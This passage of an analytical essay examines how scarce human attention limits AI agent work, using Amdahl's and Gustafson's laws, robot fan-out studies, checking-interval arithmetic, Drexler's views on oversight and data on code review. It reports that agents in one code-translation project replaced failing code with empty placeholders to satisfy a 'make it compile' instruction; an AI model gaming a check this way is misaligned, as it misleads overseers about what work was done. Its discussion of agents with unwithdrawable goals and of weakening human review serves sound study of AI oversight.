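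Carlsmith likewise separates planning from having goals of one's own. A system can plan as an agent when someone gives it a task, and have no objectives the rest of the time. He also describes how a company might automate its chief executive's long-term planning without building a single agent to do it. One system proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of these systems needs to be trying to maximise the company's earnings, but the company has designed them to plan together like an agent that serves its goal. People could also perform some of the steps, including oversight, though Carlsmith expects their slowness to become a growing burden.

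*Tools want to become agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a conclusion similar to Branwen's without relying on human attention. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal. The AI itself is one of the most powerful resources for carrying out a plan, so for many goals the best plan may be to turn it into "an agent AI with that goal". One commenter replied that an instruction to do a limited task and then stop would not produce such an agent. The post's author answered that a tool told to suggest a plan and then stop could still suggest this one. Even if he is right, the new agent would start with the goal that the person gave the tool.

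Premise 4 could still be true in a weaker form, in which people don't want agents with their own ends but get them anyway. Carlsmith compares this to making tables. If people will pay for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for tables that don't burn. Perhaps the cheapest methods of training an agent to work for weeks without help also tend to give it goals that its principal can't withdraw. Scarce attention would then explain why people buy agents that work unattended, and the training methods would explain why those agents had ends of their own. Whether the training methods have this effect is a technical question that doesn't depend on how busy people are.

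## How far waiting for human direction limits the speed of AI work

Branwen used Amdahl's law to argue that a slow overseer holds back a fast machine. The law puts a number on the delay. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI systems speed up a share *p* of it by a factor *s*. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, so the whole project now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

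Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and a person spends ten of them giving directions while the machines wait. If the machines do the other 90 hours of work ten times as fast, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast overall. If they work 100 times as fast, it takes 10.9 hours, which is 9.2 times as fast. Faster machines don't shorten the ten hours of giving directions, so the project can never go more than ten times as fast.

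Saving direction time matters more as machines get faster. If machines are ten times as fast, halving the direction time saves five hours, while doubling the machines' speed saves four and a half. If they are 100 times as fast, halving the direction time still saves five hours, but doubling their speed saves less than half an hour.

The ten hours include only the time when the person is attending to the project. Suppose she spends them making 20 half-hour decisions, and each question waits an average of three hours because she is asleep or in a meeting. The project then takes 79 hours instead of 19. She could avoid most of this delay and still make every decision, for example by having the agents send their questions before they run out of other work.

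### Amdahl's ceiling and Gustafson's reply

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl (1967) argued, without giving a formula, against computers with many processors. About 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary programs did housekeeping on data, and these seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought designers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so extra processors could make programs only five to seven times faster. He admitted that engineers had overcome each earlier bottleneck, although it was always hard to foresee how they would overcome the next.

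Twenty years later, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran three scientific programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The sequential share of these programs was between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. Amdahl's law predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for such programs, but the researchers reported 1,016 to 1,021. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, explains that people with a bigger computer usually run a bigger problem in about the same time, such as a simulation with a finer grid, rather than the same problem in less time. Sequential steps such as loading the program don't grow with the problem, so their share of the work shrinks.

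Human direction may work the same way. If the same ten hours of direction cover 900 hours of execution instead of 90, the ceiling rises to 910/10, or 91 times. With machines ten times as fast, the larger project takes 10 + 90 = 100 hours, as long as the small project took before. The person now gets 910 hours' worth of work in that time, a gain of 9.1 times. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding them. The example supports this, because putting the larger project's shares of direction and execution into Amdahl's formula also gives 9.1.

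The limit depends on whether direction time grows with the work. A chemist who has explained what she wants from a compound can have machines screen 9,000 candidates on the same instructions as 900. A charity that wants ten times as many programmes has to decide what each one is for, so its direction time grows in proportion and its ceiling stays at ten. Even the chemist gains less than her ceiling of 91 suggests, because that figure measures hours of work, and the last thousand candidates may be less promising than the first.

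### How many projects one person can direct

A person can also get more done without finishing any project sooner. Suppose a project takes her 100 hours alone, and she has ten agents that work no faster than she does. If she runs ten projects at once and spends ten hours directing each, she completes all ten in 100 hours, but each one still takes 100 hours.

Roboticists call the number of machines that one person can effectively operate at once the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. One is how long a robot goes on making acceptable progress after its operator stops attending to it, which corresponds to an AI agent's unattended working time, *N*. The other is the time the operator needs to get it going again, *I*. Each robot then takes up a share *I*/(*I* + *N*) of the operator's time, so

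fan-out = (*I* + *N*) / *I*

If an agent works for 50 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can direct 55/5 = 11 agents.

Faster agents do not necessarily increase the total work a person can direct. Suppose she spends five minutes instructing an agent, which then works for 50 minutes before it needs new instructions. She can direct 11 such agents. If the agents become ten times as fast but still need new instructions after the same amount of work, each one comes back after five minutes, and she can direct only two. Each project moves 5.5 times faster, but her total output is the same, because five minutes of her attention still starts the same amount of work. To get more done per hour of attention, she needs agents that do more with each instruction, or instructions that take less time to give.

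Extending the time a robot can go unattended can conflict with finishing its task quickly. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can reason for itself for long periods if its operator describes the world and the desired behaviour in formal logic. Writing that description could take more time than the robot's independence saves. They also point out that slowing a robot down lengthens the time it can go unattended, but this doesn't help if the aim is to arrive quickly.

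Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* with simulated robots searching a maze. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes, each with 18 robots and ten targets to find. Some robots stopped at the first obstacle, some bounced off obstacles, and some could see a short distance ahead and plan a route. The table shows the average number of active robots.

| Kind of robot | Maze with 35 per cent obstacles | Maze with 22 per cent obstacles |
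|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route | 5.1 | 9.1 |

More capable robots and easier mazes both raised fan-out, as the equation predicts. In another race, the simplest robots' fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9 when their speed tripled, so people could not keep even one fast robot moving all the time.

The experiments also showed why a calculated fan-out tends to be too high. Olsen and Wood first estimated unattended time by giving robots random goals and timing how long each ran before it got stuck. People stepped in much earlier, because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to cope. Besides giving a command, the operator has to notice which robot needs help, remember what it was doing and work out a solution. Noticing and remembering get harder as the number of robots rises.

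Studies of uncrewed aircraft also count the time that aircraft spend waiting for their operator. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, distinguish three kinds of waiting: while the operator solves the aircraft's own problem, while she deals with other aircraft, and until she responds to a new situation. When Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, included these waits in a simulation, the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by up to 67 per cent. Most of the waiting occurred because operators had lost track of the situation. Even when aircraft needed attention only in exceptional cases, the predicted number fell by 36 per cent.

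If the person with 11 agents needed four minutes to recall what each project is about, each one would take nine minutes of her attention instead of five, and her fan-out would fall to between six and seven. Recalling the state of a legal case or a software project could easily take longer. The experiments involved mazes and aircraft, so they show which delays to look for in office work but not how long those delays are.

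### Guidance from outside the loop

In section 24 of his report, Drexler distinguishes three kinds of human involvement in AI development. He argues that people confuse them when they worry that competition might push developers to remove humans from the process to speed it up, even at the expense of safety. *Participation* means carrying out steps inside the development loop, where people may hold up the steps that follow. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results to steer the research. *Monitoring* means watching things like information flow, resource use and the abilities of new components, so that people can intervene if something looks unsafe.

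In Drexler's account, human participation necessarily delays the research, but guidance and monitoring need not. People can guide the work by giving feedback that trains the systems doing the research or helps the systems managing it allocate resources. They can monitor it by reading reports while the next experiment runs. Developers could therefore fully automate the research loop while keeping human guidance and monitoring. Drexler regards participation as optional, but says it may improve the work.

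The 100-hour project could take as little as ten hours instead of 19 if the person gives all ten hours of direction while machines ten times as fast do their nine hours of work. It cannot take less than ten hours if it needs all of that direction. The project can go faster only if the machines begin the next round of work before anyone has assessed the last one, so that the same guidance covers more work. This is Gustafson's case, and it fits what Drexler describes, since the person is shaping the systems that run the research instead of approving each step.

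Drexler limits this argument to basic AI technology, such as algorithms, training methods and research tools, which need not affect the outside world directly. He excludes applications because they usually do, and many need repeated rounds of development with extensive human involvement. But one of his examples of guidance is judging new components by how well they perform when people develop applications. The best evidence about where basic research should go may therefore arrive at the slower pace of application work. Research could continue in the meantime, but some of it might go in a direction nobody wants.

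### The price of checking less often

Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target while heading into a dead end. It does well on the usual measure, speed towards the goal, but it will have to come all the way back. An AI agent that misunderstands its instructions can waste time in the same way, and it may appear to be making progress until somebody checks its work.

How often should somebody check? Let *c* be the cost of a check in agent-hours, meaning the work an agent could have done while it waits. Let *M* be the average working time between wrong turns. If the agent works for *T* hours between checks, waiting costs *c*/*T* per hour of work. A wrong turn comes on average halfway between two checks and spoils the work from there to the next one, so it wastes about *T*/2 hours. The total loss per hour of work is

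*c*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest when

*T* = √(2*cM*)

Computer engineers call this Young's formula and use it to decide how often a long-running program should save its progress in case of a crash. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, and a wrong turn spoils the work done from then until the next check, so on average each wastes half an interval of work.

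If the agent waits five hours for each check and takes a wrong turn every 40 hours on average, the best interval between checks is √(2 × 5 × 40) = 20 hours of work. In each 25-hour cycle, the agent waits for five hours, loses about five hours of work to wrong turns and does 15 hours of useful work. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, taking a wrong turn every 160 hours on average, the best interval only doubles, to 40 hours, so the person spends half as much time checking for each hour the agent works.

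The faster an agent is, the more work it could have done while waiting for a check. Suppose an agent becomes ten times as fast, makes wrong turns as often as before for a given amount of work, and still has to wait five hours for each check. In those five hours it could have done work that used to take 50 hours. The simple formula is unreliable when the interval is this long compared with *M*. In a fuller calculation that treats wrong turns as random, the best plan is to let the agent run for about five hours before each five-hour wait. About seven runs in ten will contain a wrong turn, and useful output rises only about 4.5 times.

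The same arithmetic applies to Drexler's proposal. If the original agent kept working while the person checked a copy of its results every 20 hours, it would lose no time to waiting. A wrong turn would waste about 15 hours instead of ten, because the agent would carry on until she had finished reading. The useful share of its time would still rise from about 60 per cent to a little over 70 per cent, and she would spend slightly more of her time on checks. So Drexler is right that guidance need not make the machines wait, but any work they do in the wrong direction before a person corrects them is still wasted.

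His proposal suits basic AI research when a program can do the checking. For example, an automatic test can score each attempt to train a model of a given quality with less computing power, so *c* is small. Other work has no such test. The formula also understates the case for frequent checks when the agent can do lasting damage, such as deleting records or signing a bad contract, because it counts only the time lost to a wrong turn.

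A "wrong" turn here means one that the person directing the AI does not want. An AI with its own goals would have no obvious reason to take fewer wrong turns.

### Human bottlenecks in AI research

Amdahl's law treats the accelerated and unaccelerated parts of a job as separate. Economists ask how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, and measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Let *d* be the amount of human direction and *e* the amount of machine execution, both starting at 1. A standard formula is

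output = ((1 − *p*)*d*<sup>ρ</sup> + *pe*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is one half and *d* stays at 1, this becomes Amdahl's law. The table shows the factor by which output grows when execution has a weight of 0.9 and direction stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the execution | 100 times the execution | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 63 | None |
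| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Direction has the same weight in every row, so we cannot tell how tightly it limits output just from knowing that people spend a tenth of their time on it. The limit also depends on whether extra execution can make up for less direction, for example by trying ten designs when nobody has time to choose one in advance. In AI research, even the simpler question of how well computing power for experiments can replace researchers' labour is unsettled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one attempt to estimate this and reports that it was inconclusive.

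Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better AI speeds up the search for more efficient algorithms, which in turn produce better AI. Human labour can become a bottleneck in this loop if AI agents help with only some parts of research, perhaps because they lack taste in choosing problems. Extra computing power for the agents then has diminishing returns. Shortages of data, or of computing power for training and experiments, could have a similar effect.

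Their model also shows how progress could speed up and then stall. Suppose a training method relies on two algorithms, and AI can improve only one of them. If their computing costs add up, overall efficiency *A* depends on the two separate efficiencies:

1/*A* = 1/*A*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*A*<sub>2</sub>

This limit has the same form as Amdahl's law. If two parts of the work start out equal and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and it can never more than double unless the other part improves too. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to verify, such as making trained models run more efficiently, and less in designing new model architectures, where testing an idea is expensive. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent that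 improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think agents are taking only the low-hanging fruit.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress can keep accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. The index measures AI ability by combining results from many tests. Their calculation uses recent data, which suggest that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, and that efficiency gains have a large effect on the index.

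Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9 per cent per point on the index. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, and its later model Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9 per cent a point, compounded, if AI had given them no gain at the start of that period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

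This estimate does not isolate the effect of waiting for people. Research productivity may lag because computing power for experiments is scarce, in which case deciding faster on the next experiment would help little. The supply of people who could direct AI systems has also grown along with the systems themselves. According to data that Cunningham and colleagues cite, staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose". They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

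*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research system, including its human researchers, and separates how much a better AI improves later research from how long that improvement takes to arrive. Many people can take part without greatly reducing this improvement, provided that the system evaluates and uses AI-generated contributions efficiently. Slow review would still delay it.

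Research may come to need less direction from people. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by its own models and by human researchers. Models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was judging its own products, so the figures need independent confirmation. If the figures are confirmed, machines can speed up part of the ten hours in the example. However, a system can choose the next experiment well without having chosen what the research is for.

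## How much time people spend directing and checking AI agents

To find out how much of her attention an AI agent takes, a manager would need to log the minutes she spent instructing it, answering its questions, waiting for it and checking its work, and count what got finished. Researchers seldom have such a log and mostly count what computers already record, such as how much code a team produced or how often people interrupted an agent.

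Most of the evidence comes from software development, where people started using agents early and the tools keep detailed records. A programmer who has finished a change to a shared program submits it as a *pull request*, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before someone merges it into the main version. Each pull request records who reviewed the change and how long it waited.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used these records to follow a software company whose chief technology officer asked its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

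Two AI companies have published figures about their own agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its programming agent, Claude Code, and the agents that customers build on its models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the agents that its researchers use. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he supervised dozens of agents for 11 days.

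There are also two trials that randomised whether a programmer could use AI for a given task. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the first at METR and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR (2026) reported on the second.

| Study | Sample | What it counted | What that captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 802 developers at one company, January 2024 to April 2026 | Pull requests, reviews, comments and delays | Output, waiting, and how much work people reviewed |
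| Demirer and colleagues | More than 100,000 developers, 2022 to 2026 | Code, projects and releases | Output only |
| Anthropic | Millions of interactions, late 2025 to early 2026 | Length of agents' turns, approvals and interruptions | Unattended time, and how often people stepped in |
| OpenAI | Its research organisation, mostly January to August 2026 | Agents' running time and human interventions | How often people stepped in |
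| Sumner | One engineer, 11 days in May 2026 | His own recollection | A little direction time |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 developers and 246 tasks, February to June 2025 | Time per task and how developers spent it | Direction, review and waiting |
| METR | 57 developers and over 800 tasks, from August 2025 | Time per task, as developers reported it | Total time only |

### Human time for each piece of work

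At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The number of days a month on which developers did any recorded work rose only from 14.1 to 15.2, so the time per pull request fell from about two thirds of a working day to one third. That time covers everything the developers did, including writing code, instructing agents, reviewing colleagues' work and waiting. The average time between a developer's first and last recorded action of the day also rose, from 4.7 to 5.6 hours, so the hours per pull request probably fell by closer to 40 per cent than 50.

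AI use probably accounts for much, but not all, of this saving. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they took up AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about 50 per cent. Two stricter methods, which treat the gain as a single average increase after adoption, gave estimates of 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

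How much human time AI saves depends on what counts as a unit of work. Demirer and colleagues found that people who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions that users can install). If their working hours stayed the same, the human time per commit fell by 64 per cent and the time per release by 23 per cent.

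Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck in the later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. At that value, ten times the execution only about doubled output in the earlier example. But they did not measure how long people spent reviewing, and the gap may have arisen because releases became larger or because much of the extra code was worth little. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not.

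The two METR trials come closer to measuring human time. In the first, AI made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower on projects they knew well. The programmers had expected it to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. This is a reason to be wary of any figure based on users' impressions of the time they saved.

In the second trial, ten programmers from the first took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both results are compatible with no effect. But METR thinks the true saving was larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking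 an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others from taking part.

Some programmers in METR's study worked on something else while an agent was busy, and found it difficult to say how long each task had taken them. This problem will affect any future study of this kind. A task might take an agent an hour but only five minutes of its user's time. The time a task took and the time a person spent on it used to be roughly the same, so researchers could use either to estimate the other.

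By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for fewer hours than the people worked. At the August ratio, researchers could have spent at most about 19 minutes, on average, directing and checking each hour of agent work, even if they did nothing else. But the amount of work an agent does in an hour varies, and agents spend some of their running time monitoring experiments.

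Better models may not be the main cause of these changes, even though models were improving at the same time. Developers at the company produced about 1.5 times their earlier output three months after they started using AI, and about twice their earlier output after nine months. Researchers tried to separate the effect of new models from that of practice and could not. When they tested a date on which no model had come out, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real releases. People may be learning to direct agents with less effort, and companies are also rearranging work to suit agents.

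### One engineer and 64 agents

Sumner's project is an example of how little human time a large job can take when conditions are good. He created Bun, a popular set of tools for running JavaScript programs. He wanted to translate its roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose design rules out many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Over 11 days he ran about 50 *workflows*. In a typical one, one copy of Anthropic's model Claude did a piece of work, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another corrected them. At most four workflows ran at once, with 16 agents in each.

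Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern from one language to the other, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide for the agents. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. On most days after that, he read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Within two minutes of starting the full run, the agents were interfering with one another's unfinished work. Later, they took an instruction to get the code to compile as permission to replace the troublesome parts with empty placeholders. Both times he corrected the instructions and had the agents redo the work, so a few minutes of his time could redirect dozens of them.

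He could not have checked the result by reading all of it, because the pull request added more than a million lines, too many to read in the 11 days even at one line a second, day and night. He relied on a test suite with over a million checks, on the AI reviewers, and on reading a lot of the code himself to see whether those reviewers were catching the differences that mattered. The new version introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

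Sumner kept no log of his hours. If he worked 12 hours a day throughout, he spent 132 hours on the project. He thinks it would have taken three engineers a year by hand, or roughly 5,000 hours. This is his own guess about a manual project he says they would never have done, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The saving is large even if his guess is several times too high.

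His conditions were also unusually favourable. The old program already defined what the new one should do, and he could check the new one with the test suite, which took almost none of his attention. Unlike the woman choosing between a larger kitchen and a garden, he never had to look at drafts to work out what he wanted. A new product for new customers would have taken much more of his time, however good the agents were.

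### From writing code to instructing and checking

Becker and colleagues' trial is the only one of these studies that breaks down how people spent their time. The researchers watched screen recordings of 74 tasks and labelled what the programmer was doing. When programmers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing instructions for the AI, reviewing its output, waiting for it, and doing nothing visible on the screen.

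This is a shift from doing the work to directing and checking it, with some waiting in between. We would need the same breakdown for the agents of 2026 to learn whether effort has since moved from directing to checking. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic said that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but this average does not separate instructing from reviewing or waiting.

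Directing agents still takes some effort. In the six months before OpenAI published its report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. A one-line reminder counts as an intervention, and so does an afternoon spent fixing the agent's work, so the figure measures how often agents need people but not how much time people spend on them. It also leaves out failed tasks, which presumably took researchers' time too.

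Anthropic has data on why people and agents stop to consult each other. Using Claude to sort a million cases, it found these to be among the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get test results or diagnostic information | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
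| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

Very few of these stops were about the goal itself. Only one interruption in 20 happened because the user wanted something different from what she had asked for. The rest mostly concerned information, access or method. An agent with its own goals would still need passwords and test results. It could choose between approaches by itself, but so could an agent that was given its goal by a user and told to use its judgement. The stops for approval and for vague requests, about a quarter of Claude's stops, are more relevant to the case for agents with their own goals.

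The evidence on checking is about delay and discussion. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same person in the same month. They also drew about 9 per cent more comments from people, but did not go through more rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8 per cent more rounds when the code came from AI. These figures suggest extra review work but don't show how much, because a pull request that waits an extra day may take ten more minutes of a reviewer's attention, or none.

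### Approving each step or stepping in

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. New users turned this off completely in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a *turn* is the work Claude does between starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

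The two trends are consistent if experienced users let the agent work and step in when they notice a problem, while beginners catch problems when they review actions for approval. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but an interruption in one turn out of eleven does not show that the user was watching the other ten. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up early.

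Most turns are too short for the user to do much else. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and that hardly changed over several months. If a user needs a minute to read each result and reply, she cannot keep even two agents busy with turns that short. With 45-minute turns, she could in theory keep 46 busy. Such turns are rare, but the longest turns have become longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45. That threshold then fell a little, while the number of users doubled.

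Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff also went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The longest turns grew steadily longer instead of jumping in length when a new model came out. Anthropic concludes from this that models can already handle more independence than people give them.

Anthropic supports this conclusion with METR's estimate that its model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's tests involve no human interaction and no real consequences, and the five hours are a person's working time, not the model's. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits if customers let it run for longer. A user may have good reason to keep an agent on short turns, for example because she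 doesn't yet know what she wants or is working on something that must not break.

### Reviewing less as volume grows

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of pull requests that received automated review rose quickly from 19 to 84 per cent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The table shows roughly what these changes mean for every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025.

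| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commented on the change | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not look at it, as far as the records show | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment. The records don't show how carefully people read a change before approving it, but it seems unlikely that people handling twice as many pull requests read each one as closely.

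Careful review was also slow. Before the volume rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests that a person commented on took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. This threshold climbed to about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same threshold peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more changes were merged without this kind of review.

Nothing obvious went wrong as a result. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing was unnecessary, or the AI reviewers were a good substitute. Or the damage may take longer to appear, since these measures don't cover service failures or code that later proves hard to change. Review also teaches programmers how their colleagues' code works.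 If nobody has read a third of the new code, the people directing the next change to it will know less about it.

In terms of the earlier inequality, *D* > *R* + *pL*, the company held down review time, *R*, by checking less. Whether it benefited overall depends on the probability, *p*, and size, *L*, of serious damage, which nobody has measured there. The company's response also bears on the argument about agents with their own ends, because the company didn't need a system that chose its own goals when human attention ran short. It dropped some checks and gave others to AI reviewers, each assigned only to look for faults in one change.

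The pattern is less clear in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI use. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests it comes from a small number of very prolific people.

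People reviewed less than 30 per cent of pull requests from the group the paper calls fleet operators. The volume of code from their agents may not be the only reason, because the group's review rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the paper's methods could detect any AI-written pull requests. Some of these people may run their own projects and have nobody to ask for a review. The fall from about 50 to under 30 per cent is therefore better evidence that checking declines as volume grows than the difference between fleet operators and everyone else is.

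*On Autopilot?* (2026) also finds that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little stake in a project went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from its core members. A shortage of reviewers' time does not by itself explain the difference, because busy reviewers would probably save their attention for contributors they don't know.

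### Work outside software

There is much less evidence about other kinds of work. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, nearly half were in software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and other fields each made up a few per cent at most. Across all fields, about 73 per cent of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

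People had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex work. Claude classified each action without seeing the rest of the job, so an action that seemed unsupervised may have gone to a person for approval later. Some of the riskier actions were probably tests.

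None of these figures measures how much time agents save outside software after subtracting the time people spend checking the results. There is reason to expect a smaller saving than in programming, where people can run tests and usually undo a bad change. A hospital that asks an agent to draw up a staff rota has no such tests, so someone who knows the wards has to read the rota before the nurses plan their month around it.

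## Using planning and advisory services to supply direction

Premise 4 of the attention argument was that only a system with ends of its own can relieve people of the effort of directing work. The main reply is that most directing is work that a service can do. A hospital manager who wants shorter waiting times has to find out where patients wait, think of remedies, compare them, try one, see whether it helps and decide what to try next. A service could do all of this, but the aim of shorter waiting times would still come from the manager. *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks* (2023), one of Drexler's later essays, describes planning a workflow as "an aspect of the workflow itself". The planner reports to the manager, who can approve its plan, reject it or change the aim.

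By Simon's test, a planner helps only if it absorbs more information than it passes on, so the time this saves her depends on how many questions the planner settles without her. Suppose a project involves 200 choices that would each take her ten minutes, or about 33 hours in total. If the planner settles 190 and brings her the other ten, each with a summary that takes half an hour to read and weigh, she spends five hours. If it brings her 60, she spends 30 hours and saves only about three.

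### A design service built from separate parts

Drexler uses engineering design as his example of planning because it fits limited means to limited ends. A footbridge, for example, has a budget, a site and an opening date. He admits that a good design service would look alarming to anyone who knows the literature on AI risk, because it would have to understand the outside world, make plans and discuss them with people. Bostrom had warned that a question-answering system with these abilities might recruit people as unwitting tools.

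An AGI agent could design a bridge, since by definition it could do anything. Drexler looks instead at what the job consists of, and divides it among parts that do not each need to be an agent. For a town council that wants a footbridge, they might work like this:

1. A conversational interface turns the council's words, sketches and references to other bridges into an informal description of what it wants.
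2. Another part turns the description into a technical specification, and goes back to the council as the objectives become clearer.
3. A generator proposes designs, a simulator tests them, and a scoring program compares the results with the specification and with requirements nobody mentioned, such as leaving room for boats. The cycle then repeats.
4. A shared library stores the new designs in a general form, so that later projects can build on them.
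5. Other services screen the finished designs and compare them with competing ones. Experience with the completed bridge informs later designs.
6. Separate development services build and upgrade the design system.

Human engineers organise large projects in much the same way. Drexler expects the actual components to be more specialised than this, since designing a computer chip has little in common with designing an aircraft. He argues that a single opaque agent would have to do all the same things internally.

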